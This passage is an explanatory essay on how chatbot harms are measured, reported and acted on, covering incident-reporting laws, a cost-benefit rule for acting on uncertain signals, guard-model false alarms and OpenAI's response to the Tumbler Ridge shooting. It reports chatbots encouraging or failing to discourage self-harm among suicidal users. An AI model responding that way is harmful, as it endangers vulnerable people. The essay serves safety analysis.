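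| | Harm per use rising | Harm per use falling |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure rising | Escalating | Mitigating |
| Exposure falling | Concentrating | Receding |

Analysts first define who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. They then grade the evidence for harm and the evidence for exposure, and the weaker grade applies to the whole result. Direct measurement ranks highest, followed by estimates pieced together from partial sources, then expert opinion. If the plausible values differ by more than a factor of 100, or the experts can't agree, analysts give no estimate. This framework is more explicit than the public-health study about when to give no estimate, though three people worked on both papers, so the two aren't independent.

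In their main example, Mengesha and colleagues estimated how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users. They multiplied the number of weekly chatbot users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of ChatGPT's weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. They then multiplied by the share of bad responses, which they took to be about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% after that.

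| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.6 |

Harm per conversation fell while exposure rose, so the trend was classified as "mitigating". A simulation that allowed for errors in the estimates produced the same label 58.6% of the time, "escalating" 9.8% of the time, and no clear answer the rest of the time. The total number of bad responses still grew, which the word "mitigating" could easily hide.

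The 4 million figure is probably far too high because the shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests rather than from ordinary use. Mengesha and colleagues also apply the same 0.15% to both years and to every company's chatbot, so the estimated fall in harm per conversation comes entirely from the improvement in OpenAI's test scores. That estimate may well be right, since Transluce also found that newer models respond better to obvious crises, but it isn't based on reports of harm.

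The reports could not have settled the question. A language model searching the AI Incident Database counted two harms in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Nearly all the increase came from two items, one of them OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. In the OECD's data, the researchers counted one harm in 2024 and four in 2025 after removing duplicates and general stories.

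Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than totals because a constant bias cancels out when one period is compared with another. This holds only if the bias stays constant. Several lawsuits over chatbots and suicide made the news in these years, and such publicity brings in more reports. The framework also works poorly for deliberate misuse, because attackers don't disclose how often they try. Mengesha and colleagues could not classify the trend in either cyberattacks or deepfake scams.

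### Who should have to report?

Better reports would need a better collection system. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 11 American reporting systems for drugs, transport, cybersecurity and other fields, and proposed one for AI. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. Users and businesses could voluntarily report anything less serious. Regulators would revise the list as they learned more. Reports would go to the agency that already covers the field, such as the FDA for faulty medical devices.

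Companies may hesitate to report an event that could lead to a lawsuit, so the proposal would legally protect those that report promptly and honestly, unless they were wilfully negligent. This protection is based on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation, which shields pilots and others who report safety problems from some penalties. Gailmard and colleagues also want to give researchers access to anonymised reports, as the FDA does with its drug data.

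*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which the state's governor requested, makes a similar recommendation. Gailmard and Spence were among its writers, so this isn't independent support. The report also sets out several objections:

- **Definitions.** A broad definition of a reportable event would flood regulators with trivial reports, and a narrow one would miss new kinds of harm.
- **Cost.** Someone has to investigate the reports. The estimated cost of a US system for mandatory reports of cyberattacks runs to billions of dollars over ten years, although Bommasani and colleagues expect the benefits to be larger.
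- **Compliance.** Some evidence suggests that many people fail to report vaccine reactions even when the law requires it.

Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on use, and that people can't report an event they don't recognise. They add that starting with a few severe events would leave out harms such as bias.

The objection about definitions seems the most serious, because both groups promote reporting as a way to discover harms nobody anticipated. A list of severe events written in early 2025 might well have left out emotional reliance. Still, starting with a narrow list makes sense if the two kinds of report serve different purposes. Severe events should be few enough for regulators to investigate one by one, without statistics. Evidence of new harms would have to come from the voluntary reports, where disproportionality could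 help decide which reports to read first.

Current laws cover only part of the mandatory half. Mengesha and colleagues describe the position as of May 2026:

| Law | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU's AI Office |
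| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |

New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction that requires reports specific to AI or encourages voluntary ones. The EU's definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious, and no authority has to combine the reports or publish them. California doesn't require public disclosure either. Outside researchers are therefore unlikely to get enough reports from these laws to test disproportionality analysis.

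The EU AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their products perform after release, but doesn't specify a method. A provider could use disproportionality analysis along with its own usage logs. California's rules for autonomous cars are a better model for public data, because they require companies to report collisions and miles driven. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to publish the number of conversations for each model version alongside the number of harm reports in each category.

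## When should one act on a few uncertain cases?

The safety team with 12 reports of emotional reliance can't be sure that the memory feature caused it, but the team has to decide what to do in the meantime. Waiting for proof makes sense only if the losses from acting wrongly would outweigh the harm the team could expect to prevent.

### The rule

Let p be the probability that the harm is real, C the cost of acting when it isn't, and H the harm that acting prevents when it is. On average, acting prevents harm worth p × H and wastes (1 − p) × C, so it is worthwhile if:

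p × H > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + H) > C, and therefore:

act if p > C / (C + H)

If H is 50 times C, the limit is 1/51, or about 2%, so a team can be right to act on a suspicion that is very probably wrong. Hu's formula for choosing a moderator follows the same logic. By that formula, switching moderation off is the better choice for a very rare harm unless a miss is far worse than a false alarm.

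H covers only the harm the action prevents. If a warning stops one case in ten, H is a tenth of the total damage. C includes indirect downsides, such as users who stop trusting the product.

Nobody can measure C and H exactly, but rough values are often enough. If H is between 20 and 200 times C, the limit lies between 0.5% and 4.8%, so a team that puts p at 10% should act either way. A team that thinks p is equally likely to be 1% or 9% can use the average, 5%, because the expected gain from acting is linear in p. It should investigate first if the findings could change its decision and the delay would do little harm.

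With only a few cases, p has to come mostly from experience with similar suspicions. In 2014, the Uppsala Monitoring Centre's staff accepted 3.1% of the drug-reaction pairs that vigiRank selected for them. A team with a similar record might start at 3% and adjust for the details of the new cases. An estimate of 3% would justify a step with a limit of 2%, such as a reminder to take breaks, but not one with a limit of 10%.

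### A separate limit for each action

The values below are invented. They are for a message suggesting that a user plans to hurt someone, and one unit is the harm done by one needlessly cautious reply.

| Action | C | H | Act if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the conversation | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1% |
| Send it to a human reviewer | 0.1 | 20 | 0.5% |
| Give a more cautious reply | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Block the reply | 5 | 80 | 6% |
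| Ban the user | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Report the user to the police | 500 | 2,000 | 20% |

Reporting someone to the police is the most drastic step, but here it is justified at a lower probability of attack than a ban is, because a ban does little to stop an attack and the user can open another account. A company may still ban people for breaking its rules, however unlikely an attack is, and it can often establish the violation from the text alone.

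These limits compare each action with doing nothing. If the alternative is a milder action, only the additional harm done and the additional harm prevented matter. Compared with a cautious reply, blocking does 4 more units of harm when it is wrong and prevents 30 more when it is right, so blocking is better only if the probability that the case is harmful is above 4/34, or about 12%.

OpenAI scales its responses in a similar way. Gizmodo reported that ChatGPT steers people towards help when they talk about hurting themselves. If someone seems to be planning to hurt others, the conversation goes to human reviewers, who can report an imminent threat to the police.

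### Ten thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a company handles 10 million messages a day and 1 in 10,000 is harmful. A guard model with 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1% flags 990 of the 1,000 harmful messages, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. If reviewers spend two minutes on each flagged message, they need about 366 hours of work to review one day's flags.

A second, more expensive check can remove most of this work. Suppose a larger model rechecks every flag and keeps 95% of the correct ones but only 2% of the false ones. The last row of the table instead assumes the two models tend to make the same mistakes, so the larger model keeps 20% of the false flags.

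| | True flags | False flags | Precision | Review hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model only | 990 | 9,999 | 9% | 366 |
| With a second check | 941 | 200 | 82% | 38 |
| With a second check that makes similar mistakes | 941 | 2,000 | 32% | 98 |

The larger model reads only about one message in 900, so even if it cost 900 times as much per message as the guard model, it would only double the computing bill. However, recall drops from 99% to 94%, because the second check discards some correct flags and can't recover the messages that the guard model missed. A company can raise recall somewhat by lowering the guard model's threshold, since extra false alarms now take up computing rather than staff time.

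At 9% precision, a flag justifies a more cautious reply and a human review, but nothing close to a ban. If the company banned a user for every flag, it would impose more than 3.6 million wrongful bans a year. At 82% precision, a flagged message has an 82% chance of belonging to the harm category, for example because it expresses a wish to hurt someone. The chance of violence could be far lower, since most people who write such a message may never hurt anyone.

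### How a medicines regulator handles a signal

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) regularly has to decide how to respond to uncertain signals, and it divides the decision into steps. The first two columns below follow its *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026), and the last gives suggestions for a guard-model team.

| Step | At the EMA | In a guard-model team |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Regulators and companies screen reports, studies and articles | Search flags, user reports and clusters of conversations |
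| Validation | Whoever found the signal checks that the evidence justifies more work | Remove duplicates, read the conversations, check whether an existing category covers the harm |
| Confirmation | The lead expert or country for that medicine decides whether the safety committee should discuss it | Ask a colleague who didn't find the signal |
| Prioritisation | The committee sets a timetable based on the possible impact | Rank by severity and by the number of people exposed |
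| Assessment | The committee reviews all the evidence, often with new data from the manufacturer | Compare with usage logs or run an experiment |
| Recommendation | Anything from routine monitoring to urgent restrictions | Choose from the graded actions |

Few suspected drug risks lead to regulatory action. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received about 1.77 million reports that year, and EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals, 33 validated by the EMA and 27 by national regulators. Twenty-six of these led to a change in the product information, 12 needed only routine monitoring, and one led to a formal review of the medicine. The other 21 were still open at year's end.

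Several practices in the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) are worth copying. The guideline allows protective measures before the assessment is finished, as the decision rule recommends when a measure has little downside and the possible harm is serious. It also calls for a dated record of every decision and the reasons for it. Rejection of a signal is provisional, and the record makes it easier to reopen the case if more reports arrive.

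The European Medicines Agency also keeps a list of conditions that are inherently serious and often caused by medicines. According to its *Signal management* page, reports of these conditions get special attention whatever the statistics show. A guard-model team could keep a similar list of harms for which one credible case is enough to start a review. This would help because the shrinkage methods never flag a reaction from only one or two reports.

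For the most urgent problems, manufacturers have three working days to notify regulators. Under the guideline, they should keep less urgent matters out of this channel so that it doesn't become "saturated". The EMA has seen a broad duty to notify produce few confirmed signals. In a pilot that ran from 2018 to 2025, manufacturers had to search EudraVigilance for signals on selected medicines and report any they found. They sent 61, of which regulators considered 13 valid and confirmed one. The EU has since dropped the requirement to submit such signals separately.

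The EMA's timetable would be too slow for AI. Manufacturers usually get two months to supply data, and the committee takes another 60 days to assess it. OpenAI improved its results on its emotional reliance tests in less time than that. A company with its own usage logs can also get answers much faster than a regulator that has to request data.

### What OpenAI did about distress

OpenAI's process for mental health risks has five steps, some of which resemble the EMA's. It first defines the types of harm, then measures where they arise, using tests, real conversations and user research. Outside experts review the definitions and policies. OpenAI then changes the model and the product, and measures again to see whether the changes worked. Unlike the EMA's committee, the outside experts only advise, and OpenAI decides what to do about its own product.

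Most of the changes OpenAI made in 2025 imposed little burden. Besides retraining the model, it made crisis hotlines easier to reach, moved sensitive conversations to safer models, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. A needless reminder takes a few seconds of a user's time, so the threshold for showing one can be very low. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide, such as psychosis, to its standard tests, which should help it notice if a later model gets worse again.

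In May 2026, OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which let ChatGPT consider warning signs from earlier conversations. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm or an intention to hurt others. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern.

Earlier warning signs matter because they change p. Suppose a question about a past shooting has a 0.1% chance of coming from someone planning violence, and such people are 30 times as likely as others to have shown warning signs. If those signs are present, the chance rises to about 2.9%, which is enough for a more cautious reply to the same question under the limits above.

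OpenAI reports these improvements in safe responses on tests in which the risk becomes clear only over time:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI doesn't give starting rates or say whether the figures are relative changes or percentage points. A 50% relative improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. OpenAI also used its own deliberately difficult tests, so the effect on ordinary use is unknown.

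In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. The accuracy score is a concern because a false note could make ChatGPT treat someone as dangerous in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without the notes. The notes therefore probably do little harm on average, but that is little evidence about how they affect the few users whose notes are wrong.

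OpenAI has also been adding actions between a cautious reply and a call to the police. Parents who use its parental controls already receive safety notifications about their teenagers. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults choose someone to be notified when they may need support. The user has agreed to these notifications, and although a mistaken message to a friend can be embarrassing, it usually does less damage than a mistaken police report.

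### Tumbler Ridge

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then died by suicide. OpenAI had flagged and banned the shooter's ChatGPT account about eight months earlier without telling the police, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) reports that monitoring tools had picked up chats describing gun violence. The Independent's *OpenAI employees raised alarm about mass shooting suspect months ago* reports that OpenAI flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities".

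OpenAI's staff considered contacting the police but decided against it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that the company referred users to the police only if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and that it had found no credible or imminent planning. After the shooting, employees gave information to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police.

A better guard model would not have changed this outcome. The automated system found the account and people reviewed it, so the disputed decision was whether to notify the police. The ban may have achieved little. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, told the Canadian government that the shooter had used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after the shooter's name became public.

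O'Leary also said that OpenAI's referral criteria now allow for the possibility that someone is about to commit violence without having told ChatGPT the target, means and timing, and that mental health and behavioral experts help assess difficult cases. OpenAI promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic reviews of the thresholds in its automated systems.

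New referral criteria, like new harm categories, are worth applying to old cases. O'Leary wrote that, under its new criteria, OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. Work on the criteria had begun several months before the letter, so apparently before the shooting, but O'Leary doesn't mention any attempt to apply them to accounts that OpenAI had already banned.

The next changes came in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises OpenAI's announcement that ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will answer more cautiously if a user's recent chats show warning signs. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that it will also give users under 18 less practical information about weapons. OpenAI wants to apply that limit even when a teenager's chats show no violent intent, which makes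 sense if most teenagers lose very little by not getting the information.

The courts have not yet settled who is responsible. Victims and families have sued OpenAI in the United States, and the company has filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September. The province's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to hand over the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without the chats, outsiders can't judge how strong the warning signs were.

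### Should companies call the police sooner?

Existing duties to report AI incidents mostly cover system failures rather than dangerous users, so OpenAI has largely chosen the threshold itself. British Columbia's attorney general has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable, according to The Canadian Press's *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

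One argument for a lower threshold is that a threat need not be imminent to justify a referral. OpenAI flagged the account about eight months before the attack, so its staff may have been right that nothing was imminent and still have used the wrong test. The decision rule depends on how likely a referral is to prevent serious harm. A distant threat can be just as grave as a near one, and it gives the police more time to act. However, it also leaves time for gentler steps, such as contacting someone close to the user.

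An attack also does far more harm than an unnecessary police visit. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five of them belong to people who will attack someone. These numbers are invented because OpenAI hasn't published the real ones.

| Accounts referred | Future attackers among them | Chance that a referral is right | Wrongly referred people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
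| All 10,000 | 5 | 0.05% | 1,999 |
| 500 chosen by expert reviewers | 4 | 0.8% | 124 |
| 20 with an explicit plan | 1 | 5% | 19 |

Many people would accept 124 unnecessary police visits to stop one mass shooting. But a referral doesn't guarantee that the police will stop the attacker. If they stop one in four of the attackers referred to them, there are 496 wrongful referrals for each attack prevented. That may still be worth it when eight lives are at stake, but it is a harder choice if most of the expected attacks are minor assaults.

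The harm to those 496 people is the main argument against a lower threshold. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) notes that people also discuss violence in response to the news, in fiction, or out of fear or anger. A police visit can frighten an innocent person, reveal private thoughts to their family, or turn dangerous if the person is mentally ill. The decision rule only adds up such harms, so someone who thinks it unjust to impose them on a few hundred innocent people for everyone else's safety could reject a referral that the rule supports.

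A lower threshold also affects people whom nobody reports. O'Leary defends OpenAI's caution as protecting the privacy of the vast majority, who use ChatGPT responsibly. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some who have violent thoughts will stop mentioning them, and the chatbot will lose the chance to calm them down or direct them to help. C should include this loss, though it is very hard to estimate. Police who receive thousands of weak referrals may also take less notice of the strong ones, a danger that the EMA's urgent channel is meant to avoid.

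Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement that quarter and notes that the company gave no baseline for comparison. OpenAI has over a billion weekly users, so this is about one referral for every five million users. By contrast, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of the year. The content in those cases is often itself evidence of a crime, while a report about future violence depends on a prediction.

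The revised criteria seem a reasonable compromise. Requiring a stated target, means and time would miss attackers who don't describe their plans to a chatbot. Having experts assess the difficult cases should lead to far fewer false accusations than automatic referrals would, though how many fewer is unknown. OpenAI plans to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, which would be most useful if it included how many accounts its reviewers considered and what the police found when they followed up.
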